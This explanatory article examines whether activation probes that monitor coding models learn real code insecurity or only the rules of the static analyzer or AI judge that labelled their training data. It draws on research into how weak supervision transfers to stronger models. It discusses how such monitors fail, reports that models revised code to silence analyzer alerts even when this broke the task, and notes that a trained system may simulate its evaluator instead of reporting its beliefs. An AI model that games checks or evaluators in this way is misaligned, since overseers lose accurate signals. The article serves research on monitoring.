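# Do vulnerability probes learn insecurity or the rules of the tool that labelled their training code?

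## What is a vulnerability probe, and who decides which code counts as insecure?

A vulnerability probe is a small classifier that predicts from a language model's internal activations whether a piece of code is insecure, meaning that the code has a flaw an attacker could exploit in its intended setting. To train one, researchers run code already labelled secure or insecure through the language model and fit the classifier to predict the labels from the resulting activations. The labeller is whatever supplies those labels, which can be a program, a second language model, a test suite or a person.

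For *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, Yan and Yao (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, write Python for a range of programming tasks. One program made a web request with `requests.get(url, verify=False)`. The argument `verify=False` switches off the check on the server's certificate, so an attacker on the network could pose as that server. CodeQL, GitHub's static analyzer (a program that checks code against rules without running it), labelled the program vulnerable. Yan and Yao repeated this for thousands of programs and trained probes to predict each program's CodeQL label from the activations that Llama produced over it.

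Suppose such a probe gives the `verify=False` program a high score. The probe may be detecting the rule pattern, which is the feature of the code that makes the labeller flag it (here, a web request with one particular argument). This is the rule-pattern hypothesis. The insecurity hypothesis is that the language model represents, somewhere in its activations, that an attacker could exploit the code, and that the probe may have found this representation. Both hypotheses make the same prediction wherever CodeQL's label is right, so accuracy measured against CodeQL's labels does little to separate them.

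A probe for the rule pattern and a probe for insecurity would give different scores to code that CodeQL gets wrong. A developer's script might use `verify=False` to reach a test server on the same machine, where nobody can intercept the traffic. The probe for the rule pattern would score this script high, while the probe for insecurity would score it low. A web function that deletes a user's account without checking who sent the request contains none of the listed calls, so only the probe for insecurity would have reason to score it high. Real probes may detect some of both, or rely on something that only correlates with the label, such as the length of the code.

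Whether a probe has learned insecurity or only a tool's rules determines whether it is worth using to monitor a coding model. Probes are attractive because they are fast. The probe-based detector in *REVA* (Lbath and Amini, 2026) screens a function in about one second, while detectors that reason through several model calls took from about two minutes to over an hour and a half under load. But static analyzers such as CodeQL are also fast, and they don't need access to a model's activations. A probe that only reproduces CodeQL's flags adds little to CodeQL and misses the same vulnerabilities.

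The difference also matters to researchers who study what models represent. Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, compared probes with the same models' yes-or-no answers about code and concluded that the activations carry a security signal that prompting misses. Wiryadi's labels came from developers' patches. If they had come from an analyzer, the same result could have meant only that the model represents which function the code calls, which nobody disputes.

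### From code to a score

A language model breaks text into tokens (words, fragments of words or symbols) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called the token's hidden state at that layer. "Activations" is a broader term for all the model's internal values of this kind. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in every hidden state, so a 200-token function yields about 26 million numbers. A hidden state can include information from all the earlier tokens as well as its own. For example, the state at `False` in `verify=False` can reflect that the call is a web request and perhaps that the request carries a password.

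Nobody knows in advance which layer holds the most useful signal, so researchers try many. Yan and Yao trained a separate probe on every layer. Wiryadi searched across layers and chose layer 7 in one model and layer 21 in another. Lbath and Amini combined four layers spread between 38% and 85% of the model's depth.

A function has many tokens, but the probe needs one input of fixed size. Pooling combines the tokens' hidden states into that input. Mean pooling averages them, as Yan and Yao do over the tokens of the model's response. Last-token pooling keeps only the final token's hidden state, which can contain information from all earlier tokens. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025) uses last-token pooling for probes that decide when to correct a model's hidden states as it writes. Max pooling keeps the highest value across all tokens for each number in the hidden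 state, and attention pooling learns how much weight to give each token.

The choice of pooling method can matter a good deal. When Lbath and Amini replaced attention pooling with a plain average, accuracy fell by 4.2 points, which they take to suggest that the evidence of a vulnerability lies in a few tokens. One would expect this whether the probe had found the flaw itself, which often sits in a line or two, or the name of a listed function.

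The usual probe is linear:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the pooled hidden state, a list of 4,096 numbers in Llama's case. The weights w form a list of the same length, and w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The bias b is a single number added to that sum. The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. This number, p, is the probe's estimate of the probability that the labeller marks the code insecure.

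Training adjusts only w and b, not the language model. It reduces the average of the loss −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], where y is 1 if the labeller marked the code insecure and 0 if it did not. Whether the code is actually insecure affects the loss only through y, to the extent that the labeller is right.

The standard reason for keeping the probe simple, given in *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* (Melo, Catarino and colleagues, 2026), is that a more complex classifier could assemble an answer from weak, scattered signals, and its accuracy would then be poor evidence of what the language model encodes directly. A linear probe can only weigh and add the numbers it receives, which guards against crediting the model with the probe's own work. It does not exclude the rule-pattern hypothesis, because a weighted sum may detect `verify=False` just as easily as insecurity itself.

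Researchers often report a probe's performance as AUROC (or AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike accuracy, AUROC needs no cut-off between "secure" and "insecure" scores. Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026), in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, trained probes on the last token of a prompt, before the model had written any code. The probes' AUROC averaged 0.753 for flaws in which the code fails to validate its input, which means they ranked a random pair correctly about three times in four. It averaged 0.674 for flaws that depend on one local choice, such as a weak algorithm. In these figures, the labeller decides which examples count as positive or negative, so a probe that perfectly copied the labeller's judgements, including its mistakes,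 would score 1.

Those flaw types come from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard catalogue of software flaw types. Improper certificate validation is CWE-295 and code injection is CWE-94. A CVE, as Wiryadi explains, is a single disclosed vulnerability, which carries one or more CWE labels. Yan and Yao trained their probes separately for each CWE. Wiryadi instead trained one probe per model across four CWEs and tested it on other CWEs. A probe trained on a single CWE can rely more on a narrow rule pattern, because one or two function calls may account for most of the positive labels.

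### How each labeller reaches a verdict

The simplest analyzer rules match a construct in the program. CodeQL's rule for the opening case, CodeQL's *Request without certificate validation*, covers a request that sets `verify` to `False` or `0`. Bandit, an analyzer for Python, has an equivalent in Bandit's *B501*, which returns a high-severity finding. Yan and Yao give a pair of lines that shows how little separates the two labels:

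```python
response = requests.get(url, verify=False)   # flagged
response = requests.get(url)                 # not flagged: checking is the default
```

As CodeQL describes the rule, whether code violates it depends only on the argument, not on which server the address points to or what the request carries.

Other rules follow data through the program. Taint tracking starts from a source, a place where untrusted data enters, and checks whether that data can reach a sink, an operation that is dangerous when an attacker controls its input. Semgrep's *Taint analysis*, part of the documentation of another analyzer, adds two further terms: propagators, such as assignments, carry the taint along, and sanitizers, which check or transform the data, remove it. Here the source is a parameter in a web request and the sink is Python's `eval`, which runs text as code:

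```python
backup_list = request.args.get('backups', '')   # source: text from the visitor
backups = eval(backup_list)                     # sink: runs that text as Python
```

A visitor can make the server run Python code by putting it in the `backups` parameter. CodeQL's *Code injection* rule covers this flaw, and its *Deserialization of user-controlled data* rule applies the same idea to operations that rebuild objects from stored data. Yan and Yao's safe version changes the second line to `backups = backup_list.split(',')`. The visitor's text still flows in, but it no longer reaches an operation that executes it.

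Data stays tainted when a program changes it. In an example from CodeQL's *About data flow analysis*, if x is untrusted and the program computes y = x + 1, then y is also tainted, even though its value is different. According to the same document, the tool cannot compute flows through library functions whose source code is unavailable, and some behaviour becomes clear only when the program runs. Analysts also choose between local analysis, which stays inside one function, and global analysis, which covers the whole program but takes more time. A taint-tracking label therefore depends on the tool's limits and the analyst's choice of analysis as well as on the code.

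Analyzers also disagree about which code is insecure. CodeQL's code-injection rule concerns user input. The guidance in Semgrep's *python code injection* is to use `exec`, which like `eval` runs a string as code, only on text fixed in the program itself. A function that calls `exec` on a string from the company's own configuration file violates Semgrep's guidance but may pass CodeQL's rule. Probes trained on the two tools' output would then learn from opposite labels for the same code.

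Neither kind of rule detects missing safeguards well. Rahman, Akil and colleagues (2026) observe in *SPLASH* that analyzers excel at finding dangerous code that is present, but a missing authorization check or an omitted password salt often leaves no pattern for a rule to match.

An AI judge is a language model prompted to judge whether code is vulnerable. Rahman and colleagues ask, "Does this implementation contain a security vulnerability? Answer with Yes or No only." Researchers can use the model's written answer, or compare the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no" to get a graded score. Wiryadi did both. An AI judge has no published list of rules, so its rule pattern is whatever in the code changes its answer, which researchers have to find by experiment. In principle it can detect a missing check, but it can also react to a function's alarming name.

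Security tests run the code. In the CWEval benchmark, which Sternfeld and colleagues used, every task has a functional test, which checks whether the program does its job, and a security test, which checks for one particular CWE. Rahman and colleagues describe a program by DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B that screens a user's arithmetic expression against a blocklist and then passes it to `eval`. The program passes the unit tests but fails the security test. Because the test result depends on what the program does, it is a closer measure of insecurity than a match on the word `eval`. But a program that passes a test for one CWE may still have other flaws. A label can also combine security with functionality. One of the two targets that Sternfeld and colleagues trained probes on was whether a program is both functional and secure, so a probe for that target can get part of its score by predicting which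 programs will fail the functional test.

A fix pair is a function from real software before and after developers patched a vulnerability. Researchers label the earlier version vulnerable and the patched version secure. Lbath and Amini trained on 3,789 such pairs in C and C++ from the PrimeVul dataset, and one of the datasets that Melo and colleagues used contains 1,618 pairs from commits that fixed known vulnerabilities. The two versions share an author and a codebase and differ mainly in the patch, which removes many shortcuts that a probe could otherwise take. This labelling still assumes that the patch fixed the reported flaw and that the new version has no other.

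Human reviewers are slow, but they can consider the code's intended setting, as the definition of insecurity requires. They can ask who controls the input and what an attacker would gain, and in the best case they prove the code is insecure by demonstrating an exploit.

### Why model-written code usually gets automatic labels

A fix pair exists because somebody found a flaw, reported it and wrote a patch. Code that a model has just generated has no such history. Yan and Yao built a substitute for their dataset, CODESEC-PAIRS, by sampling ten responses to the same prompt and matching a safe one with a vulnerable one. These pairs resemble fix pairs, but their labels came from CodeQL rather than a developer.

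There is too much code for humans to review. Rahman and colleagues generated 63,684 programs with 12 models. At ten minutes a program, one reviewer would need more than five working years to label them, and coding agents write far more than that in daily use. Security tests could replace human review here only because the programs were written for 899 tasks that already had such tests. Rahman and colleagues point out that ordinary development lacks these tests, because someone who already knows the vulnerability has to write one for each task.

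The remaining options are analyzers and AI judges, which can label any number of programs on any task, but with error rates that differ from tool to tool. In Yan and Yao's study, one author marked 500 programs by hand to check an AI judge of functional correctness, but the security labels came from CodeQL. Yan and Yao do not know how many flaws CodeQL missed, so they advise reading their vulnerability rate as a rate of detectable vulnerabilities.

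## How can a probe end up learning the labelling rule?

Every flaw that CodeQL missed in Yan and Yao's programs has the label "secure" in the training data, and every false alarm has the label "vulnerable". The loss depends on the label L (the y in the loss formula above), not on the truth Y, which is 1 if the code is insecure. Training therefore favours the probe that best predicts L, even if another probe would predict Y better.

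Let S = 1 if the code contains the rule's pattern, and S = 0 otherwise. Under a simple rule, such as the one for web requests without certificate validation, S determines L, because CodeQL flags all code with the pattern and no other code. The probe's weights w define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the score depends on how far a hidden state lies along it. If some direction separates code with the pattern from code without it, a probe that uses this direction can output nearly 1 for all flagged code and nearly 0 for the rest. Its loss then approaches zero, the lowest possible value. A probe for insecurity cannot reach so low a loss, because it disagrees with every label that CodeQL got wrong.

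All this requires that S be easy to read from the activations, and there is good reason to expect that it is. The pattern is a short piece of text in the input, a language model has to track which functions the code calls in order to continue it, and probes tend to decode the type of flaw more easily than whether the code is vulnerable at all. Insecurity may be harder to read because it can depend on who controls an input or where a server is located, which the code may not show.

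### An example with 1,000 snippets

Suppose an analyzer flags every snippet that contains a particular call and nothing else. In this invented dataset, 300 of the 1,000 snippets contain the call:

| Contains the call | Truly insecure | Label | Snippets |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | insecure | 200 |
| yes | no | insecure | 100 |
| no | yes | secure | 100 |
| no | no | secure | 600 |

A probe that reads the call agrees with the labels on 100% of the snippets and with the truth on 80%. It raises 100 false alarms and misses 100 insecure snippets, which are exactly the analyzer's own mistakes. A probe that reads insecurity agrees with the truth on 100% and with the labels on 80%. Measured against the labels, the first probe has an AUROC of 1 and the second has 0.76. The first can bring its average loss close to 0, while the second can do no better than 0.48. (Giving every snippet a 30% chance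 of a flag would score 0.61.)

Researchers usually guard against overfitting by testing a probe on held-out code, which catches a probe that has memorised individual snippets. But a probe that has learned the analyzer's labelling rule gets a perfect score, because the same analyzer labelled the held-out code by the same rule. Researchers who select probes by this test will therefore choose that probe over one that has learned to recognise insecure code.

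In practice, a probe can usually combine evidence of the call with evidence of insecurity. In a simplified case, the hidden state has one number for the call and one for insecurity, each 0 or 1. Training starts with both weights at zero and a bias that matches the 30% rate of flags. The first step changes each weight in proportion to the difference between that number's average in flagged code and its average in unflagged code. For the call, the difference is 100 percentage points, because all the flagged snippets contain it and none of the others do. For insecurity, it is about 52 points, because 67% of the flagged snippets are insecure, compared with 14% of the others. After this step, the probe uses both numbers, with about twice as much weight on the call. As training continues, the call's weight comes to dominate, because the label depends only on whether the call is present.

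If the researcher stops training early, the probe keeps some of its weight on insecurity. But after that first step, it gives a higher score to a safe snippet that contains the call than to an insecure snippet that doesn't.

### Errors that wash out and errors that don't

No labeller is perfect, and wrong labels alone do not doom a probe. Suppose that errors depend only on the true class: the labeller flags secure code at a rate r0 (false positives) and passes insecure code at a rate r1 (false negatives), whatever the code looks like. For a piece of code x, the chance of a flag has two parts. Either the code is insecure and the labeller catches it, or the code is secure and the labeller flags it by mistake:

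P(L=1|x) = (1 − r1)·P(Y=1|x) + r0·(1 − P(Y=1|x))

which simplifies to

P(L=1|x) = r0 + (1 − r0 − r1)·P(Y=1|x)

This is a straight line in P(Y=1|x) that slopes upward whenever r0 + r1 is less than 1. Code that is more likely to be insecure is then also more likely to be flagged, so a probe that correctly ranks code by its chance of being flagged also correctly ranks it by its chance of being insecure. *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* (2023) shows that, under errors of this kind, optimising AUROC on the noisy labels is consistent with optimising it on the true ones.

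In the invented dataset, r0 is 100/700, or about 0.14, and r1 is 100/300, or about 0.33. If the same number of mistakes fell at random within each class, those rates would not change. The probe for insecurity would still agree with the labels on 80% of the snippets, but the probe for the call would now agree on only about 70%, so held-out accuracy would select the right probe.

An analyzer makes more mistakes on some kinds of code than on others. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) observes that heuristic labelling rules may be both noisy and systematically biased. In *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) prove the general version of the formula, which lets both error rates vary with the code, as r0(x) and r1(x). The slope then varies from one snippet to the next, and the order of the snippets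 can change. Suppose one snippet has a 90% chance of being insecure and a 40% chance that the labeller flips its label, while another has a 70% chance of being insecure and a 5% chance of a flip. The labeller flags the first 58% of the time and the second 68%, so the labels rank the safer snippet as more likely to be insecure.

Some of this variation is harmless. Menon and colleagues show that if, for every x, the chance of a flip is below one half and the same for both classes, the best yes-or-no classifier stays the same. The ranking is also preserved under a stricter condition, roughly that errors concentrate on borderline cases. They tested this kind of error on handwritten digits, flipping about 30% of the labels, mostly on images that were hard to tell apart, and a linear model still classified 94% of clean test images correctly. Human reviewers may well err in this way, but a rule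 does not. It mislabels the earlier script that uses `verify=False` with a local test server every time, although that case is easy for anyone who knows the setting.

A fixed rule is the limiting case of the formula. If the code contains the call, r0(x) is 1 and r1(x) is 0, and if it lacks the call, the values are swapped. The two rates add up to 1 in both cases, so the slope is zero and the label depends only on the call. Menon and colleagues exclude this case by assumption, because such a label carries no information about the truth at x. Their guarantees also assume that the classifier can be chosen from all possible classifiers, while a linear probe is restricted to linear ones.

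Error rates that differ between flaw types cause a related problem. Suppose an analyzer catches 95% of disabled certificate checks but only 10% of missing authorization checks. A probe trained on both will learn to score missing authorization as nearly safe, even if the language model represents the danger well. *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022) warns more generally that if the noise can vary arbitrarily between groups of ranked items, the noisy labels can favour the worse of two scoring functions.

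### The case for hope: students that outgrow their supervisors

CodeQL gives the same verdict every time it analyses the same code with the same settings, so none of its errors is strictly random. An error is still effectively random for a probe if nothing in the activations predicts it. The probe cannot reproduce such errors on new code and can only average them out. Experiments support the idea that models trained on flawed labels do this, and sometimes outperform whatever labelled their data.

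The best-known evidence comes from OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), which trained a small language model on true labels, used its predictions to label new data, and trained a larger model from the GPT-4 family on those labels. The larger model was usually more accurate than the small one. The paper measured success as the "performance gap recovered", which is the larger model's gain in accuracy over the small model as a share of the gain it makes when trained on true labels. With labels from a GPT-2-level model, GPT-4 recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. On predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the larger models recovered only about 10%.

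Burns and colleagues also measured how often student and supervisor agree. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time, a student that always answers correctly will agree with it 70% of the time, and any agreement above that means the student repeats some of the supervisor's mistakes. Agreement was consistently high and often noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy, so the students were copying errors. The repeated-error rate, the share of the labeller's mistakes that the probe also makes, measures this directly. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues suggest that the mistakes of smaller models are hard for pretrained models to fit, at least with limited data.

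These experiments mostly retrained the whole student, whereas training a vulnerability probe leaves the model unchanged. Burns and colleagues found a similar pattern when they froze the models and trained only linear probes. In one test, they took labels from AlexNet, an old image classifier with 56.6% accuracy. A linear probe trained on those labels, using the activations of a much better model, reached 64.2% accuracy, compared with 74.9% when trained on the true labels.

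A probe might use CodeQL's labels only to find a concept that the language model already represents, and then apply that concept where CodeQL fails. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) includes "coarse logical rules" among the cheap label sources that a student model may improve on. In its theory, however, the student corrects the supervisor's mistakes on the condition that it cannot fit them without making additional errors.

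### Why the hope fails for many rules

A probe that reads `verify=False` can fit CodeQL's mistakes without learning anything more, so it does not meet that condition. Burns and colleagues tested similar situations. In one experiment, they took a GPT-4-family model's activations on a set of science questions and gave the supervisor only the first k numbers of each hidden state. The student was a linear probe on all the numbers, so it could reproduce whatever the supervisor did. It was barely more accurate than the supervisor, and it agreed with the supervisor's labels much more often than those labels were correct. They then replaced these labels with true labels, randomly flipping enough of them to match the supervisor's accuracy. This time the student was much more accurate than its labels.

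A third version combined the two by randomly flipping some of the labels from a supervisor that used 300 numbers. The student was about as accurate as this supervisor had been before the flips, because it had removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones. A probe trained on an analyzer's output may well do the same, learning the analyzer's rule without the random errors in its labels.

An argument like `verify=False` comes close to writing CodeQL's label into the code. The most direct parallel is a test in which Burns and colleagues added a sentence to every prompt giving the supervisor's answer, so the student could read the label in the text. The share of the performance gap that the student recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. They also tested a training method that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when those contradict the labels. This method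 had recovered about 0.8 of the gap on the original tasks, but it recovered an average of 0.046 when the prompt included the answer.

Later theory makes the condition more exact. According to *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a student is affected by the supervisor's mistakes that it can express through its main internal representations. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analyse the case closest to a vulnerability probe, a linear classifier on frozen activations, though with squared loss instead of the usual loss. In their analysis, the student inherits all of the supervisor's error that its activations can represent and none of the rest. In one of their examples, supervisors with the same average squared error of 5 leave the student with an error of 3 or 6, depending only on whether the student can represent the larger part of the supervisors' error.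 A labeller's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how good a probe trained on its labels will be.

*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds that, in linear regression, a student can filter out a teacher's random variation, but whatever the teacher is structurally unable to learn limits how well the student can do, because the student has to discard information it could have used. An analyzer with no rule for missing authorization checks labels all code with that flaw secure. A probe that learned a general signal of danger from the activations would be penalized on each of those programs.

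More optimistic results concern other kinds of labeller. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyses a model in which the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth would cut the student's to a hundredth. The teacher in this model errs because its network is narrower than the student's, not because it follows a rule. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap on a chat dataset with small open-weight models, and a group of Claude agents raised this to 97%. The supervisor was a small language model, and the gains vanished in production, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*.

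What a probe learns from an analyzer's labels probably depends on the rule that produced them. If the rule matches one argument in one call, the activations almost certainly encode that pattern, and the probe should copy the rule's errors. A taint-tracking rule may depend on a function in another file, or on a library whose source code CodeQL did not have. If the language model was given only one function, its activations contain no information about what happened elsewhere. The resulting label errors will be partly random with respect to the activations, so the probe has a real chance of improving on its labels. It can also learn a cruder pattern that correlates with the rule, such as the presence of `eval`.

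An AI judge's errors are harder to classify, because the judge and the probed model may be similar. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examined 12 supervisor-student pairs on 15 language tasks. Li and Cai cite it as evidence that the student's gain depends on how well the two models complement each other, as well as on the supervisor's accuracy. If the judge is closely related to the probed model and mistakenly reacts to alarming function names, the probed model may represent those names in much the same way. The probe could then learn the judge's mistake as easily as it learns a rule that flags listed calls.

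### More labels from the same tool

Training a probe on more data helps with random labelling errors, which average out, but not with errors that follow a rule. If the analyzer in the invented example labelled a million snippets from the same source, 100,000 would be safe snippets with a flag and 100,000 would be insecure snippets without one. The probe that best fit the labels would still be the one that reads the call, and the extra data would only make training more likely to find it. Burns and colleagues similarly argue that, with infinite training data, a student model trained simply to fit its supervisor's labels should end up imitating the supervisor perfectly.

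Experiments and theory suggest that more data can even do harm. Burns and colleagues saw students improve and then get worse within one pass through the training data, as they began to fit the teacher's errors. This happened much faster when the errors had an easy pattern, with the wrong labels on the longest prompts. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) proves for a simple linear setting that the student beats its teacher only when the number of teacher-labelled examples lies in a middle range, because too few examples give too little signal and with too many the student fits the teacher's noise.

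Collecting more varied code, though a better idea, also fails if the same tool labels it. If a researcher added thousands of scripts that use `verify=False` harmlessly, to break the link between the argument and insecurity, CodeQL would flag every one and so strengthen the link between the argument and the label. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) found something similar with images in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*. They trained classifiers on top of frozen vision models, using datasets in which the background usually predicts the correct label, such as water behind waterbirds. A teacher model, trained on data in which at most 5% of the images broke this correlation, labelled the images used to train its students. The students consistently outperformed the teacher when their images had the same imbalance, but the improvement shrank as their images became more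 balanced. In their theory, a large enough mismatch between the teacher's and students' data can remove the improvement, even with unlimited labels from the teacher.

Keeping only the correct labels does not help either. That would leave 200 insecure snippets with the call and 600 secure ones without it. The two probes give identical answers on all 800, so the labels don't favour either one. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar general result for AI systems trained to answer questions. If training depends only on the system's behaviour, it may produce a system that simulates its evaluator instead of reporting its own beliefs, even if every evaluation during training was correct.

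Researchers lack information about Y in cases where it differs from L. Li and Cai construct two worlds with the same inputs, weak labels and trained students, but different truths. In one world, a student trained on the first supervisor's labels does better than that supervisor, and in the other it does worse. A researcher cannot work out which world she is in from any amount of further unlabelled data, but she can from a few clean labels. When the task is to choose among supervisors, the number of clean labels she needs depends on how many directions remain in doubt, which is always fewer than the number of supervisors, and not on the thousands of dimensions in a hidden state. In the invented dataset, a reviewer who checked 50 snippets at random would expect about ten on which the two probes disagree. If she picked only from the 200 disputed snippets, every one she checked would count for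 one probe and against the other.

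## How often are analyzers and AI judges wrong about insecure code, and in what pattern?

A probe can learn a labeller's mistakes only if those mistakes are regular. Static analyzers make many mistakes, even on programs that experts wrote to test them. *CASTLE* (Dubniczky, Horvát and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 250 short C programs covering 25 CWEs, with six vulnerable programs and four safe ones for each. It tests 13 static analyzers, ten language models and two formal verification tools, which look for a mathematical proof that a program can fail.

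CodeQL did best among the static analyzers. It found 45 of the 150 flaws, for a recall (the share of real flaws that a tool reports) of 29% by the paper's count. It also made 49 false reports, for a precision (the share of a tool's reports that are right) of 48%. Semgrep had a recall of 23% and a precision of 34%. Some tools reported far fewer flaws but were right more often. The Clang Analyzer, for example, had a precision of 87% but a recall of only 9%. Splint, by contrast, produced 1,027 false reports on 250 programs.

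CASTLE's programs are hand-written and average 42 lines, but a probe that monitors a coding model has to handle code written by a model. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026), reviewers checked 1,080 Python programs by GPT-4o, ten for each of 108 tasks, and found 39% of them vulnerable. CodeQL had a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.34, and Semgrep had a precision of 0.52 and a recall of 0.54. The reviewers checked each program only for the single CWE its task targeted, so some of the "secure" programs may have other flaws. *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (2025) reports similar averages for CodeQL, with a precision of 0.625 and a recall of 0.284. CodeQL's recall is therefore around 0.3 on three different test sets.

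Precision is harder to interpret, because it depends on how much of the code is insecure to begin with. If 60% of programs are insecure, a tool that flags at random has a precision of 60%. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) compared the precision of Semgrep and Bandit with the share of programs that were insecure, using three sets of Python tasks and counting only programs that worked. On BaxBench, a set of web applications, they attacked each running program. With code from DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, 38.6% of the flagged applications were exploitable, compared with 41.0% of all working applications, so flagged applications were no more likely to be exploitable than the rest.

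The table compares how often analyzers flag insecure and secure code. The Lunghi rows all use programs written by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. Except in the last row, the figures for secure programs follow from the published precision, recall and base rates.

| Programs and tools | Who or what decided which code was insecure | Insecure programs flagged | Secure programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's Python, CodeQL (Firouzi and Ghafari) | Human reviewers | 34% | 11% |
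| GPT-4o's Python, Semgrep (Firouzi and Ghafari) | Human reviewers | 54% | 32% |
| RiskyPy, Semgrep and Bandit (Lunghi and colleagues) | An AI judge | 94% | 86% |
| BaxBench, Semgrep and Bandit (Lunghi and colleagues) | Live exploits | 32% | 36% |
| SecEvalPlus, Semgrep and Bandit (Lunghi and colleagues) | Security tests | 4% | 2% |
| 899 tasks, four analyzers (Rahman and colleagues) | Security tests | 15% | 12% |

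In the earlier notation, the two percentage columns are 1 − r1 and r0, and the difference between them is the average slope that links the chance of a flag to the chance of insecurity. On GPT-4o's Python it is a little over 0.2 for both tools. Everywhere else it is below 0.1. RiskyPy's high flag rates are built in, since its creators kept only tasks on which Bandit or Semgrep had flagged a model's solution. Even there, the tools flagged secure and insecure programs almost alike. (On PrimeVul's real-world C and C++ functions, three analyzers in Lbath and Amini's study were also at chance, with accuracies of 50.8% to 51.3%.)

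### When two analyzers read the same code

Some pairs of analyzers agree much more often than others. In *SecDrift* (2026), Bandit and Semgrep both flagged 363 of the 515 model-written programs that at least one of them flagged (70%), and Semgrep found nothing that Bandit had missed. CodeQL and Semgrep overlap much less. Firouzi and Ghafari's rounded figures imply that both tools flagged about 166 of the roughly 485 programs that at least one flagged (34%). Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), is about 0.33 for this pair. These estimates are rough because the paper's overall accuracy figures don't quite fit its precision and recall.

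A few rules account for much of the pattern. According to Lunghi and colleagues, Semgrep and Bandit share rules for `eval`, `pickle` (which rebuilds Python objects from stored data), shell commands and XML parsing. These constructs dominate RiskyPy, where each tool flagged 90% of DeepSeek's programs. On BaxBench, Semgrep flagged 34% of DeepSeek's applications and Bandit flagged 0.8%. The most frequent alert on that benchmark comes from one Semgrep rule about the network address a server listens on. In these data, the tools disagree mainly because one has an active rule that the other lacks, and much less because they classify the same construct differently.

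When two tools agree, they may be making the same mistake. In Firouzi and Ghafari's data, 76% of the programs that both CodeQL and Semgrep flagged were vulnerable, a higher rate than for either tool alone. But Semgrep also raised about 40 of CodeQL's roughly 70 false alarms, compared with the 22 or so expected if the tools' errors were independent. Both tools missed the same 42% or so of the vulnerable programs, where independent errors would give about 30%.

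### Dangerous calls with harmless inputs

The Semgrep rule that fires so often on BaxBench flags servers that listen on 0.0.0.0 and so accept connections from any address. On a developer's laptop, this can expose an unfinished program to everyone on the network. But BaxBench runs each application in an isolated container, and its specification requires this setting so that the tests can reach the server. The rule matches one string in the code, while the reason the alert is wrong is in the task description and the way the program will run. Lunghi and colleagues also showed the alert to the models while they were writing the code. The models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, although their instructions gave the task priority over the alert, and this typically made the application unreachable.

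Taint tracking produces false alarms of a different kind. *ZeroFalse* (2025) describes a program from the security organisation OWASP in which a visitor's text enters a list, and operations on that list ensure that only a harmless value reaches the database query. A simplified version in Python might read:

```python
values = ["safe", param, "also safe"]   # param: text from the visitor
values.pop(0)                           # removes the first item
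bar = values[1]                         # always "also safe"
sql = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + bar + "'"
```

CodeQL flags the OWASP program for SQL injection because it treats the whole list as tainted once the visitor's text is inside, and does not track which item the program retrieves. *ZeroFalse* attributes such errors to a deliberate trade-off in which analyzers often treat every path through a program as possible, so they miss fewer flaws but raise more false alarms.

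False alarms like this recur. *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop* (2025) cites Reynolds and colleagues, who identified 27 false-positive patterns across three commercial analyzers.

An experiment by Lunghi and colleagues suggests how loosely an analyzer's warnings can be connected to security flaws. They had Qwen2.5-72B revise its RiskyPy programs until Semgrep reported nothing or five rounds had passed. Among working programs, the share with no Semgrep or Bandit findings rose from 23% to 88%, but the share that an AI judge considered secure rose only from 42% to 54%. The comparison is imperfect because the revisions broke about a third of the working programs, and those that still worked may not be typical. Even so, the revisions mostly removed patterns that the analyzers' rules match, rather than making the code more secure.

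### Silence where a check is missing

Rahman and colleagues observe that when a check is missing, a rule often has nothing to match. If a program should have verified the visitor's permissions and didn't, it still has the code that would have followed the check, but that code may be identical in a secure program.

Their example is a program that stores a user's password as `sha256(pw)`. The function turns the password into a fixed-length code. Without a salt, a random value mixed in before hashing, two users with the same password get the same code, and an attacker can look up common passwords in a precomputed table. The same call is normal in a program that checks whether a download is intact, so a rule against every such call would raise false alarms in ordinary software. A more precise rule would have to detect that `pw` is a password and that it was hashed without a salt. Rahman and colleagues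 report that omissions like this are the most common kind of flaw in their insecure programs, which helps to explain why analyzers found a flaw of the right type in only 15% of them.

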